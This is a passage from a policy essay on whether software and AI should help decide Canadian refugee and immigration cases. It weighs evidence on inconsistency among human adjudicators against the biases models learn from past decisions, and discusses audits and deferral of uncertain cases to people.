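The caseloads differ too much for the gap to show that officers make more false refusals. Most PRRA applicants had already lost a refugee claim, so fewer of them should qualify. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA, 2025), which also opposed the bill, attributes the low PRRA rate to the procedure's role as a last resort. If 63 of every 100 IRB claimants and 33 of every 100 PRRA applicants qualified, error-free decisions would produce these same rates. The PRRA rate may now rise as people who have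 never had a hearing enter the process, even if officers judge cases no more accurately than before.

An acceptance rate also depends on which files it includes. From January to September 2026, IRB members accepted 72 per cent of the claims they accepted or rejected, but only 37 per cent of all files the Board closed.

### One mistake in thousands of files

Software can give many people the same wrong answer. If IRCC divided the files of 500 recently widowed visa applicants equally among 100 officers, and ten officers wrongly treated widowhood as a reason to refuse, they would refuse 50 people. A program that made the same mistake and had the power to refuse could refuse all 500. IRCC's triage tools cannot refuse applications, though a bad rule could send all 500 for a full review and make them wait.

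A supporting tool could do worse damage in refugee claims. An interpreter who confuses "cousin" with "brother" affects a few hearings, but if every office used the same translation program, the same mistake could create a false contradiction in every file in that language.

The reply is that a shared mistake is easier to find and fix. If ten officers each make five bad refusals, the errors may look like ordinary variation, whereas an auditor can run test cases through a program and compare the results. Evans Cameron and colleagues cite an argument by Jon Kleinberg and others that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. Once staff correct the program, every later applicant benefits, without anyone having to retrain 100 people.

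The first text filter in Rehaag's study selected Federal Court decisions that named the RPD or the RAD, so it missed older judgments that referred only to the Immigration and Refugee Board. A manual check of 50 excluded decisions found one refugee case. Rehaag then widened the filter, ran the model on 1,995 more decisions and recovered 397 relevant ones.

That supports the reply, though some luck was involved. If one in 50 excluded decisions was relevant, a random check of 50 would still find none about 36 per cent of the time. Rehaag could also recognize a missing case when he saw one, whereas an auditor looking at a rejected refugee claim often cannot tell whether the claimant was lying. A researcher can reprocess 1,995 court decisions without hurting anyone, but a department that corrects a translation error cannot bring back the people it has already removed.

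Human decision-makers also share mistakes. Just under two-thirds of the adverse credibility findings in Evans Cameron's sample relied partly on assumptions about how frightened people behave, such as that they flee at once or never return home. She argues that research on risk contradicts many of those assumptions. In an article for Forced Migration Review, she criticizes Canada for giving its adjudicators hundreds of thousands of pages about other countries but none of social science about how people think and act.

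Finding a shared mistake doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. The United States has had a one-year asylum deadline since 1996, with more exceptions than Canada's. Philip Schrag and colleagues, whose research Rehaag summarizes, estimated that without the deadline, about 16,000 more asylum applications, covering more than 21,000 people, would have been granted by June 2009. Some of those people could still seek a narrower form of protection from an immigration judge. Congress kept the deadline even though the rule was public.

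## The case for machines from human inconsistency and delay

The man in file C does not choose which member hears his refugee claim. If one member would accept him and another would refuse him on the same evidence, his safety depends on a scheduling decision, and banning AI does nothing to change that. The best argument for using AI even in hard streams starts from this problem:

1. Officials should treat like cases alike.
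2. Human decision-makers often fail to do so.
3. Software can apply one standard to everybody.
4. Delay is itself harmful, and software can reduce it.
5. Keeping AI out therefore protects a flawed system at the expense of the people who have to go through it.

The argument does not depend on software being especially good at judging people. It compares software with the officials Canada actually has.

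### When two cases are alike

In 1940, US Attorney General Robert Jackson told Congress that it was "repugnant to one's sense of justice" for a judgment to depend largely on which judge happened to hear the case. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) quote him at the start of *Refugee Roulette*, their study of US asylum decisions.

For refugee claims the principle is strict, because a claimant who meets the definition is entitled to protection. If two members reach opposite results on the same claim, at least one has made a mistake. But two officers could lawfully give the family in file B opposite answers. Treating two very similar families differently for no reason would still be unfair. However, an officer who had to match every earlier decision would be following a rule, and Parliament created the H&C power for people whom the rules do not fit. The consistency argument is therefore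 weaker in file B than in file C.

Somebody also has to decide which cases are alike. A program can compare families only on the facts in its data, such as years in Canada and number of children, but the most important fact may be in a teacher's letter.

### Separating the official from the cases

If one member accepts 80 per cent of claims and another accepts 40 per cent, the first may be more generous, or may hear more claims from a country where persecution is easy to prove.

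Random assignment makes the second explanation unlikely, because across 1,000 files each member would get roughly the same mix of strong and weak claims. A gap in acceptance rates too large for luck must then come from the members. The gap also sets a minimum for how often they would disagree. If their rates differ by 40 percentage points, then in every 100 claims the first member would accept at least 40 that the second would refuse. The real number could be higher, since two members who each accept half of all claims might accept opposite halves.

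Ramji-Nogales and colleagues had data close to this ideal. They collected about 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. Officers interview many applicants first, and judges hear the cases officers do not grant. Regional offices assigned files to officers at random, and court administrators divided cases among judges without regard to the merits of each case.

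In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88 per cent. If their cases were comparable, at least 83 of every 100 Colombian applicants would have lost before the first judge and won before the second. In one regional office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from zero to 68 per cent, and one officer decided 273 Chinese cases without granting any.

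Ramji-Nogales and colleagues count someone as an outlier if their grant rate differs from the office's average by more than half of that average. This measure exaggerates some of the contrasts between offices. Where the average is 15 per cent, anyone below 7.5 or above 22.5 per cent is an outlier. Where it is 72 per cent, only someone below 36 per cent can be, because the upper threshold would be 108 per cent. Luck can also make someone an outlier. An officer with only 25 cases, each with a 15 per cent chance of success, would fall outside the 7.5 to 22.5 per cent range about a quarter of the time. But luck cannot explain 273 refusals in a row or, if their caseloads were anything like normal, the Miami judges' grant rates.

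Courts did not assign cases to judges entirely at random. Cases that returned to a court usually went back to the original judge, some courts gave one judge all the cases of unaccompanied children, and administrators could stop sending new cases to an overloaded judge. These exceptions look too small to explain an 83-point gap.

Other comparisons in the same study are weaker because applicants were not randomly assigned to the groups being compared. Chinese applicants won 7 per cent of the time in Atlanta and 76 per cent in Orlando, but applicants go to the court for the area where they live, and people from different parts of China may settle in different cities. Applicants with lawyers won about three times as often as those without, but lawyers may turn away weak cases. The European Union's asylum agency (EUAA) reports that recognition rates for Somalis are around 20 to 30 per cent in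 some European countries and over 90 per cent in others. These countries may receive different groups of Somalis, and some grant national forms of protection that the rates exclude.

The US study is old, but TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) still found wide disparities between judges. TRAC is a nonprofit research group that collects US government records.

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suggest that decisions may vary because some officials are more sceptical of applicants than others. They knew of no evidence that disagreements about the law were the main cause. Female judges granted asylum at a rate 44 per cent higher than male judges did, and judges who had worked in immigration enforcement granted it less often the longer they had worked there. Members can also disagree about the same evidence because one resolves doubt in the claimant's favour and another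 does not. Parliament could set a rule for how human members resolve doubt, and this would not require any software.

### The Canadian figures

Rehaag has published annual figures on individual IRB members for over a decade, and the Refugee Law Lab's *Refugee Law Data* lists editions up to 2025. Rehaag's *2024 Refugee Claim Data and IRB Member Recognition Rates* (2025) shows that 25 RPD members each decided more than 30 claims and accepted all of them. Another member, who decided at least 30, accepted 3.3 per cent.

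To allow for different caseloads, Rehaag calculates each member's predicted acceptance rate from their claimants' countries of origin. If half of a member's claims came from a country with a 90 per cent acceptance rate and half from one with a 50 per cent rate, the member's predicted rate would be 70 per cent. The member who accepted 3.3 per cent of claims had a predicted rate of 70.3 per cent. Another accepted 24.5 per cent and had a predicted rate of 82.8 per cent.

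The RPD does not assign claims at random, so these gaps are weaker evidence than the ones in Miami. Some members specialize, and two claims from the same country can be very different. The Board also accepts some claims on paper, which changes the mix of claims left for hearings. Suppose members accept 80 of 100 claims from one country, 50 of them on paper and 30 of the remaining 50 after a hearing. A member who only held hearings would accept 60 per cent and look 20 points too strict, even if every decision was right. Rehaag publishes separate tables without the paper decisions for this reason. Still, the sorting would have to be extreme to turn a predicted acceptance rate of 70 per cent into an actual rate of 3 per cent, and nobody outside the Board can check whether it was.

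Appeals show a similar spread. Among RAD members who decided at least 30 cases in 2024, the share of claimants' appeals that succeeded ran from 4.8 to 69.1 per cent. Overall, 30.6 per cent succeeded. So the man in file C could be lucky or unlucky in which member decides his case at both stages, though an appeal can also succeed on new evidence. The Refugee Law Lab has also collected Federal Court dockets, which lets researchers compare outcomes at the last stage.

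### A doubtful figure of 58 per cent

Raman, Vera and Manna (2022) make a much stronger claim in *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*. They analysed nearly six million US immigration court proceedings since 1980 and concluded that the political climate and the individual judge together matter more to the outcome than the merits of the case. If that were true, almost any program that ignored politics would be an improvement.

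The study had no data on the merits of the cases, so it compared each case with others from the same court and five-year period whose applicants had the same nationality. A judge's "cohort consistency" score is the average share of matching cases in which other judges reached the same decision. A case's "partisanship" score is the share of matching cases that had the opposite outcome under a president from the other party or in a state that voted the other way. A statistical model using both scores accounted for 58.54 per cent of the variation in decisions.

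Both scores already contain the decision that the model is supposed to predict. If judges grant 10 per cent of a group of matching cases under presidents of either party, politics makes no difference in that group. Yet every refusal gets a partisanship score of 10 per cent, because a tenth of the comparison cases were granted, and every grant gets 90 per cent. The model could then tell grants from refusals perfectly, and politics would appear to explain every decision.

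Raman and colleagues acknowledge some of this "leakage" but still present the figure as a main finding. When they used only each judge's average consistency score, the model was right slightly less often than a rule that always predicts refusal. The paper adds little to the case that human decision-makers are inconsistent. The comparisons within single courts and offices are much stronger evidence.

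### One standard can be the wrong one

A program with fixed rules gives identical files the same answer, so it would solve the problem of the two Miami judges, though its answers could still be wrong.

Suppose 1,000 people make refugee claims and 550 of them are refugees. Of those 550, 100 truthfully disclosed a sexual assault, but only late in the process. A program rejects anyone who adds a serious event late and decides the other 900 claims correctly. Human members decide 80 per cent of claims correctly, whoever the claimant is, and each member errs independently of the others.

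| | Human members | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer when the same file is decided twice | 68% | 100% |
| Correct decisions | 800 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| False grants | 90 | 0 |
| False refusals, late disclosers | 20 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| False refusals, other refugees | 90 of 450 | 0 of 450 |
| Late disclosers still refused after a second decision | 4 | 100 |

The program is perfectly consistent, but it is always wrong about one group. It is also more accurate overall, with 100 false refusals to the members' 110, so someone who cared only about totals would choose it. The best reason not to is that a second member would accept 16 of the 20 late disclosers whom the first refused, while running the program again would not reverse any of its refusals (last row). Appeals work partly because people disagree. Real members are less independent than the ones in this example, since they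 may share the same false ideas about how victims behave, so a second opinion helps less in practice.

A developer could fix the rule about late disclosure, but only after someone noticed that the 100 people were not ordinary failed claimants.

Refusing nearly everyone also produces consistency. US immigration judges granted asylum in only 5.5 per cent of cases in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). Two judges who each granted 5.5 per cent of the same cases would agree on at least 89 per cent of them, even if they never granted asylum to the same person. This high rate of agreement would not be evidence that they were refusing the right people.

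The American change also shows how far a government can shift decisions. During the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, 279 immigration judges resigned or were fired, about 38 per cent of those employed at the end of fiscal 2024. TRAC also looked at 130 judges who decided cases throughout fiscal 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of cases in 2026 than in 2021, by an average of 33 percentage points. Policy, detention and the mix of cases also affect these rates, so the rise does not prove that judges are now refusing refugees they would once have accepted. But a government that wanted a similar shift from software might only have to change a threshold, rather than replace judges.

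Large language models may not even provide consistency. Their answers depend on the exact wording of the input, so rewording a file can change the result. The man in file C might say that police "held me for three days", or an interpreter might write that he "was in custody from Monday to Wednesday". A member would normally treat these as the same fact. A language model might too, but this is not guaranteed. Some models also generate text partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same file on two attempts. Developers can reduce that randomness, but this does not make the model treat two wordings alike. The IRB could test the effect of wording by having translators prepare several faithful versions of old testimony and counting how often the model's recommendation changed.

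### What speed could offer, and where else to find it

A faster decision would spare the woman in file D much of the harm of waiting. In file C, it would also mean fresher testimony. Even a refused claimant may be better off learning the outcome before spending years building a life in Canada.

Software saves time only on the steps it performs. Suppose a member spends two hours reading a claim, three in the hearing and five writing reasons. A tool that halved the writing time would cut the total from 10 hours to 7.5, so the same members could decide a third more claims. Hiring a third more members would have the same effect and cost more, but the person who heard the witness would still write the reasons.

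Supporters can fairly reply that governments have not hired enough members, so without software the queue may be longer. This is a good argument for tools that save clerical time, but a weaker one for letting software judge credibility, because a government that will not pay for more members is also unlikely to pay for careful checks on the software.

Simpler procedures are another possibility. In 2025 the IRB finalized 11,700 claims, about 15 per cent of its 78,000 finalizations, by reviewing the file without a hearing, according to its *Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration (CIMM)* (2026). The Board describes the initial sorting as "an administrative transaction, not a decision", and a member who receives a file can send it to a full hearing. Like a PRRA decided on paper, the process would suit file D but not file C. Since the RPD cannot reject a claim without a hearing, a careless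 paper review is more likely to wrongly grant a claim than to wrongly refuse one.

*Accepting Asylum Claims Without a Hearing*, a critique from the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, finds no evidence that the policy reduced the backlog, which kept growing while the Board used the policy. But claims rose steeply in those years, so the backlog could have grown even if the policy saved staff time. The Board would have to compare the staff time spent on similar claims with and without a hearing to find out how much it saved.

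Deciding cases faster can change the results even when people make all the decisions. Under reforms in 2002, the US Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from immigration judges, began deciding most asylum appeals through one member instead of three, often with little or no explanation. The backlog shrank, but Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that the share of asylum appeals decided in the applicant's favour also fell, from 37 per cent in fiscal 2001 to 13 per cent the next year and 11 per cent by 2005. The faster procedure may not have caused the whole drop, because the attorney general had also removed several members and fear of foreigners had grown after the attacks of September 2001. A tribunal that adopted AI to save time would need to monitor its acceptance rate as closely as its backlog.

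### Using software to check people

The evidence suggests that human decision-makers treat similar cases differently. Software could find these differences and leave people to deal with them, so the evidence does not show that software should decide the cases.

An audit program might predict each member's acceptance rate from the claimants' countries, the types of claim, the year and whether there was a hearing. Rehaag's predicted rates are a simple version that uses only country. The program would then list the members whose actual rates were furthest from the prediction. A human reviewer would read the files behind the largest gaps and look for an explanation, such as a specialty the program had missed.

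A closer check would use pairs of claims with nearly the same recorded facts and opposite outcomes. Several members could decide both claims from the record without knowing the original results. If they also split, the claims were probably hard to decide. If they all disagreed with one of the original decisions, the Board would have good reason to review other decisions by the member who made it.

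The Immigration and Refugee Board already pays for a human review of quality. For its *Quality performance in the Refugee Protection Division 2025*, the law professor Paul Daly assessed 70 cases against 24 indicators, fewer than one in every thousand claims the Board finalizes in a year. A careful reader can find poor reasoning in 70 files, but so few files spread over many members cannot show that one member accepts 3 per cent of claimants when colleagues would accept 70 per cent.

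Raman and colleagues want the US government to use statistics to find outlier judges, then train and supervise them. Their own score would be a bad way to find them because it favours judges who refuse more often. About 13 per cent of the applicants in their data won asylum. If that rate held in every group of matching cases, a judge who refused everyone would agree with 87 per cent of colleagues' decisions, and one who granted half at random would agree with 50 per cent. Women also scored lower than men on average, so a search for low scorers would tend to pick out more women, a risk Raman and colleagues recognize.

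An audit should therefore not treat the average as the right answer. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues reject quotas because an office's average could itself be too high or too low. They would rather have the officials with the highest and lowest rates talk to each other and, if that failed, decide some cases together in panels of three. They report that Canada's IRB tried something similar in the late 1990s. When two regions' acceptance rates for the same country differed by more than 30 percentage points, the IRB checked whether its information about the country was current and encouraged members to discuss the difference.

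A government could use an audit's results to punish members. WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* reports law professor Stephen Legomsky's warning that politicians might respond to inconsistency by firing judges whom officials consider outliers. An audit is safer if its results go to the people who train members, not to anyone who can dismiss them. Members also need to know that a high or low rate will lead to questions about their files, not to a target for next year.

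The IRB could probably use software to audit its final decisions without changing its ban, which covers "preparing and deciding cases". The criticism that excluding AI protects a flawed system is therefore fair only if a ban also prevents such audits. An audit would come too late for claimants Canada had already removed, and it could help others only if the IRB reopened doubtful refusals.

The need is greater for PRRAs because IRCC does not publish the decisions, so outside researchers cannot compare officers as Rehaag compares IRB members. IRCC could make that comparison itself or give the records to someone independent to do it.

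## What a model learns from past decisions

A developer who wanted software to judge refugee claims would probably start with the IRB's decades of past decisions, which a machine-learning program could search for facts that tend to go with acceptance. The only label available for each file is the member's decision to accept or reject the claim. Nobody has a reliable record of which claimants were actually refugees.

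An asylum case has a correct answer, even though the data doesn't contain it. Whether the police held the man in file C is a matter of fact, and so is whether he would be in danger if he went back. Raman and colleagues go too far when they write that there is no objectively "correct" asylum decision to compare a judge's decision with.

Some other models have labels that someone can check. *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (2023) is about software that recommends where to settle refugees. For each location, developers train a model on refugees who went there earlier to predict, for example, whether at least one member of a new family will find a job. An official can find out later whether anyone did. Labels for visitor visas can be checked only in part, because IRCC can find out whether the visitors it admitted left on time, but the people it refused never had the chance to.

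### How a model can be 99 per cent accurate and still fail refugees

In this invented example, 1,000 people from one country claim protection, and 500 of them are refugees. Two hundred of the claimants, half of them refugees, left home on their own passports. Officials assume no government would let a wanted person through the airport, so they refuse all 200. They decide the other 800 claims correctly. They therefore refuse 100 of the 500 refugees, or a fifth.

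A developer trains a model on these decisions and tests it on another 1,000 claims with the same mix, which the same officials decided in the same way. The model's decisions match the officials' on 990 claims, including all 200 from people with passports. In the other ten, it refuses five refugees whom the officials accepted and accepts five people whom they rightly refused. The table compares this model with an imaginary one that is always right.

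| | Agrees with the officials | Is actually correct | Refugees refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the officials' decisions | 99% | 89% | 105 of 500 |
| Model that is always right | 90% | 100% | 0 of 500 |

The developer can see only the first column of figures, so would choose the wrong model. The perfect model is marked wrong each time it accepts a refugee whom the officials refused. More testing against the same record would not help, because the record contains those mistaken refusals.

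Lowering the threshold would not help either, even to the 10 per cent that applies if a false refusal is nine times as bad as a false grant. Half the claimants with passports qualify as refugees, but the model puts their chance near zero because officials accepted none of them. Its figure is the chance that an official would accept the claim. The man in file C has a passport and arrived by air, so a tribunal that mistook this figure for his chance of being a refugee would refuse him under almost any threshold.

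Scattered mistakes do much less damage. Suppose the officials had refused the same number of refugees for no consistent reason, perhaps because some members were more sceptical than others. They would still have accepted 80 per cent of people with files like these, so the model would predict acceptance for all of them. It would then be more accurate than the officials, though its agreement with their decisions would fall to 90 per cent. Given how much members differ, this is the strongest argument for training on old decisions. Combining many members' decisions can cancel out their individual quirks, but the model will still learn any false assumption that most of them share.

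A model trained on H&C decisions would learn how generous officers had been, because these decisions have no correct answer to learn. It could also learn officers' legal errors. For example, a model trained on files from before *Kanthasamy* might keep applying the hardship "test" that the Supreme Court rejected.

### What the prediction studies found

Researchers have been predicting asylum decisions for about a decade. The studies below show how easily an accuracy figure can mislead, but they date from 2017 to 2023 and are not evidence of what current software can do.

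Chen and Eagel (2017), in *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?*, used 492,903 US hearings before 441 judges between 1981 and 2013. Their model was a random forest, which combined the predictions of 1,000 decision trees. For each year, they trained it on all earlier cases and then predicted outcomes for the next 12 months. Its 137 inputs included the applicant's nationality and family size, the judge's sex and previous decisions, the amount of news about refugees and the weather at the court, but not the applicant's story.

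By 2013 the model was right 82 per cent of the time. Its accuracy over the whole period, calculated from the counts in the study, was 78 per cent, while predicting a refusal every time would have been right 75 per cent of the time. The model predicted 172,532 grants, but judges refused 78,067 of those applicants. Chen and Eagel count all of these refusals as errors by the model. Some may have been errors by the judges, but there is no way to tell from the data which ones.

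One of the model's most important inputs was the judge's average grant rate, which included decisions the judge made after the case being predicted. When Chen and Eagel removed inputs that contained later information, accuracy averaged 79 per cent over the years, and nationality became about five times as important.

Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017), in *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, tried to predict US asylum decisions using only what was known on the day a case opened. Of their 602,500 records, 35 per cent were grants, so predicting refusal every time would be right 65 per cent of the time. Using the judge's identity alone raised accuracy to 71 per cent, and adding the applicant's nationality raised it to 76. With everything known at the start, including the hearing location and whether the applicant had a lawyer, the model reached 82 per cent. The abstract gives 80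 per cent for judge and nationality alone, but the paper's results do not support that figure.

Dunn and colleagues also found that the most predictable judges held fewer hearing sessions before deciding. They suggest that these judges may have made up their minds early, but acknowledge that a judge who refuses nearly everyone is easy to predict for that reason alone.

An outcome can also be predictable because officials are applying the law correctly. A model could probably predict from her country and religion that the woman in file D will win, and those are the facts on which her claim should succeed. Writing about Denmark in *Machine Learning and Asylum Adjudications*, Katsikouli, Byrne and colleagues (2022) warn that a model's high accuracy does not prove officials are biased, since an applicant's nationality, religion or gender may be part of the reason they are in danger.

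Katsikouli and colleagues collected about 8,000 published summaries of decisions by Denmark's Refugee Appeals Board from 2003 to 2020. Immigration officials had already refused every applicant, so the model had to predict whether the board would overturn the refusal. Software extracted 13 facts from each summary, such as ethnicity, marital status and year of entry. The researchers then tried six kinds of model on every combination of those facts, roughly 8,000 in all.

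Accuracy ranged from 22 to 92 per cent, depending on the model, the facts and the sample. One simple method scored about 78 per cent on the full set, where refusals were far more common than grants. On a sample with equal numbers of each, it scored between 44 and 62 per cent, so it had mostly been predicting "refused" by default. A researcher who published only the best result could have claimed that Danish asylum decisions are almost completely predictable.

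In the same data, the software detected contradictions in nearly 40 per cent of the cases, but the board overturned refusals almost as often in those cases as in the rest. This may mean that the board gave contradictions little weight, or that the software was poor at finding them.

*Danish Asylum Adjudication using Deep Neural Networks and Natural Language Processing* (Muddamsetty, Jahromi and colleagues, 2023) describes a later Danish model that used the case files themselves. The researchers removed the board's reasoning from 14,987 files and trained a neural network on the rest, which often included the applicant's interview. The best version got 85 per cent of cases right, a measure the paper calls overall recall, but refusing everyone would have scored about 84 per cent. The model identified 96 per cent of the refusals but only 31 per cent of the grants, so it would have refused more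 than two-thirds of the people the board accepted. Another version identified 57 per cent of the grants, but only about a third of the grants it predicted were correct.

Canadian decisions have served as training data too. *The Human in the Feedback Loop* (Kinchin, 2024), a law article on predicting refugee decisions, describes AsyLex, a project that used 59,112 Canadian decisions from 1996 to 2022 to extract facts and predict outcomes. It was meant to help practitioners review cases. A refugee lawyer has good reason to want to know what a member is likely to decide, even if that decision would be wrong. But a member who used the same prediction to decide the case would be relying on how colleagues had decided earlier ones.

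### When the past is a poor guide

Refugee claims are about future danger, and Kinchin argues that this undermines the usual way of training models, which relies on data about the past. A model that finished training in December has no data on a coup the following March, and it may keep predicting refusals for people whom the coup has made refugees. Retraining helps only after members have decided enough new claims. Katsikouli and colleagues cite a model of European Court of Human Rights decisions whose accuracy fell from 75 to 58 per cent when its developers were slow to update it.

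Chen and Eagel thought they had found an example of this in their results. They traced about 40 per cent of their model's errors to applicants from Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in one court in the early 2000s, and suggested that the Second Congo War might explain them. The figure is hard to believe as stated. Forty per cent of all the errors would be about 43,000 hearings, but in Dunn and colleagues' larger set of US records, the fifth most common nationality had fewer than 28,000 cases across all courts. Chen and Eagel may have meant only the errors from those years, or the nationality code may be wrong.

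The law also changes. The Danish board overturned unusually many refusals in 2013 and far fewer the next year. Katsikouli and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the board changed how it interpreted the law for certain claims, and first-level officials then followed. A model trained on 2012 decisions would have learned the interpretation the board was about to abandon.

New kinds of persecution are even harder for a model to handle. Suppose a government starts arresting people for what their relatives abroad post online, and only ten people have ever made such a claim in Canada. Chen and Eagel stopped dividing cases into smaller groups once a group was down to 25. A model built that way could not put these ten people in a separate group. It would group them with earlier claimants who looked similar on paper, perhaps people from the same country with no political activity,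 and base its prediction on how those earlier claims were decided.

Canada seldom learns what happened to people it removed, so mistaken refusals stay in the data as if they were correct. Kinchin warns that a model trained on this data can create a feedback loop. Suppose the IRB let the model in the passport example decide claims and retrained it each year on the results. When members decided claims, they might occasionally have accepted someone with a passport, and the next model could have learned from those decisions. Once the model took over, those acceptances would stop, and each year's refusals would become further evidence for refusing later claimants with passports.

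Removing race from the data may not remove its influence either. If officers had been harsher on Black applicants, a model without a field for race could still pick up much of that pattern from nationality, language and place of birth. A developer could drop nationality from a visitor visa model and accept some loss of accuracy, but a refugee model needs the claimant's country because the danger depends on it. An auditor could compare claimants from different ethnic groups in the same country, but some of them may be in danger because of their ethnicity.

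### Language models and the missing test

A large language model can avoid some of these problems because nobody has to train it on IRB files. A member could give it the legal test, this month's country reports and a hearing transcript, and ask for an assessment. It could take account of a coup that happened last week. It might also suggest explanations for how a wanted man left the country on his own passport, such as a bribe or a police force that does not share its lists with the airport.

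That last ability matters because, as Kinchin argues from Evans Cameron's work, deciding a refugee claim means looking for the best explanation of incomplete evidence, which differs from extending a pattern found in earlier cases. Kinchin does not think generative AI can reason in this legal sense, but she was writing in 2024, and only tests of current models could show how well they do it.

A language model still learns from what people have written, including their stereotypes and their theories about how refugees behave. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) gave 10,000 pairs of invented immigrants to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, two OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. They asked the model to imagine being a US immigration officer and choose, in one word, the better case for admission. The profiles varied at random in nine ways, including sex, education, job, country and reason for coming.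 They compared the models' choices with those people had made in a similar exercise in an earlier survey.

The models generally chose the same kinds of people as the human respondents did, but often by much wider margins. By the study's estimates, if two applicants differed only in that one had a job contract and the other planned to look for work, GPT-4 would choose the one with the contract about 99 times in 100, compared with about 65 for the human respondents. GPT-4 also rejected almost everyone who had once entered the United States without authorization. That would be a serious fault in a refugee system, because many people in danger cannot get a visa. GPT-4 slightly favoured people escaping persecution over people joining their families, while GPT-3.5 did the reverse.

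When Mao and Zhao also asked the models to explain their preferences, the answers suggested extra security checks for people from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia. But in the 10,000 choices, most of the differences between countries were too small to rule out chance, and GPT-4 favoured Iraqi and Sudanese applicants over Indian ones, the comparison group. GPT-3.5 also produced an argument, familiar from Bill C-12, that someone fleeing persecution who had visited the United States several times before might be insincere, because they could have sought asylum earlier.

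None of this tests asylum decisions, because the profiles contained no testimony, the prompt set no legal standard, and a forced choice between two strangers has no correct answer. Both models are old, and newer ones may not share their exaggerated preference for applicants with jobs, or may have a different one.

Research on 2026 models has tested tasks closer to those in a refugee system. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias in leading models, includes an exercise in which a model summarizes a refugee claim for the officer who will decide it, using at most 100 words and including the details that matter to credibility. A biased summary could do real harm in file C, but writing one is a different task from deciding whether the man is telling the truth.

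Rehaag's study of late claims instead tests whether models can find answers that are already in the text of a decision. In all 200 cases he compared, for example, his two models agreed on whether a Federal Court judgment belonged in the study. But a member or judge had already decided each case and written down the result, so a person can check the models' answers by reading the text.

There is still no established public test of whether a 2026 model can decide asylum claims correctly or judge a claimant's credibility. A language model can be trained without labelled local cases, but testers need those labels to score its answers. If they take the labels from old decisions, the test again measures agreement with officials. A current model might already judge claims better than the average member, but there would be no good way to prove it.

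### Finding better answers to learn from

Appeals are a source of better labels because a second decision-maker has looked for mistakes in the first decision. Denmark is a good place to try this, since every refusal goes to the appeals board automatically. In Canada a claimant has to file an appeal, and PRRAs would supply no appeal results. The appeal member may also share the first member's assumptions.

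A low threshold can prevent false refusals once appeals have corrected even some of the wrong labels, although it had no effect when they were all wrong. Suppose that appeals reversed half of the 100 wrongful refusals in the passport example. The final results would then show 50 of the 200 claimants with passports accepted, and a model trained on those results would put such a claimant's chance of acceptance at 25 per cent. With a 50 per cent threshold, the model would still refuse them all. With a 10 per cent threshold, it would accept them all, which would prevent 100 false refusals but cause 100 false grants.

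The IRB could also ask panels of experienced members to decide old claims again without seeing the original results. If two of three accepted a claimant, the label could record that split instead of a plain yes. Having three members decide each of 2,000 files would require 6,000 extra decisions, which is a lot for a tribunal with a backlog. A panel reading a transcript also cannot question the witness. And if all three members believed that people wanted by the authorities never travel on their own passports, they would all make the same mistake, so a panel should include people who know how police and airports work in the country concerned.

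A smaller set of files might come closer to the truth because decisive evidence turned up after the decision: a court record confirmed an arrest, a claimant admitted to lying, or a human rights group found a removed person in prison. These cases would be too few and too unusual to train a model, but testing a model on them could show whether it consistently gets them wrong. Canada could find more such cases by following up with people it removes, if it could do so without drawing the attention of the police they fled.

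An auditor could also use test cases to measure a program's bias. The auditor would submit the same file twice, changing only a detail that should not matter, such as the spelling of the claimant's name, and see whether the result changed. The auditor does not need to know the correct decision to run this test, which is far harder to run on a human member, who would remember the first file. But if the auditor changed the religion in file D, the result should change, so somebody who understands refugee law has to decide which differences are improper.

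Besides auditing members' past decisions, software could alert officials to bias while they work on a case. University Post's *New AI model to transform how asylum cases are judged* reports on a five-year Danish project that aims to predict how religion, nationality or education can affect an asylum case, so that caseworkers can avoid bias. Kinchin describes a Swedish proposal in which software would warn an official when a case resembled earlier ones prone to discrimination. Someone would first have to identify the likely mistakes in those earlier cases. Governments may not welcome findings of bias. Kinchin reports that France banned this kind of prediction after a French project used machine learning to show that some judges rejected far more appeals against expulsion than others.

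The hardest reply to answer is that people learn from the same flawed record. When Danish practitioners look for earlier cases to guide a new decision, they search the same summaries that Katsikouli and colleagues used. A new IRB member reads past decisions and listens to colleagues, and may pick up the false assumption about passports in the first month. Anyone who rejects a model because its labels are unreliable cannot treat the members who produced those labels as a reliable standard.

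But people can correct this kind of error in a single case without waiting for the record to change. The man in file C might explain that his brother paid an officer at the airport, and the member could question him and then drop the assumption. A model limited to 13 recorded facts could not use his answer. A language model could read it, but the tribunal would still need a way to know whether the model had given it the right weight.

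## Whether uncertain cases should go to people

A department can let software approve routine files and give people the rest, as IRCC does with visitor visas. The argument for dividing harder streams the same way is that some cases are highly uncertain, a system can identify them, and people decide them better than software does or have a better claim to decide them, so those cases should go to people.

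A model's score does not show why a case is uncertain. The model might give one file a 50 per cent chance of success because evidence is missing, and another the same score because officers who agreed on every fact would still reach different decisions. It might also give 50 per cent to a third, from a claimant whose government fell last month, because its data include no similar cases. A country expert could help with the third file but not the second.

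### When software should hand over a file

Deferral is when a model passes a case to a person because its prediction is too uncertain. The acceptable level of uncertainty depends on how well a person would handle the case, since people also make mistakes and usually take longer. Software should decide a file only when the expected harm from its errors is less than the expected harm from a person's errors and delay.

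As before, *p* is the applicant's chance of qualifying, *R* the harm from a false refusal and *G* the harm from a false grant. If software picks the less harmful answer, its expected cost is the smaller of *pR* and (1 − *p*)*G*. If a person has a chance *e* of getting any file wrong, and the extra wait costs *w*, a human decision costs

*e*[*pR* + (1 − *p*)*G*] + *w*.

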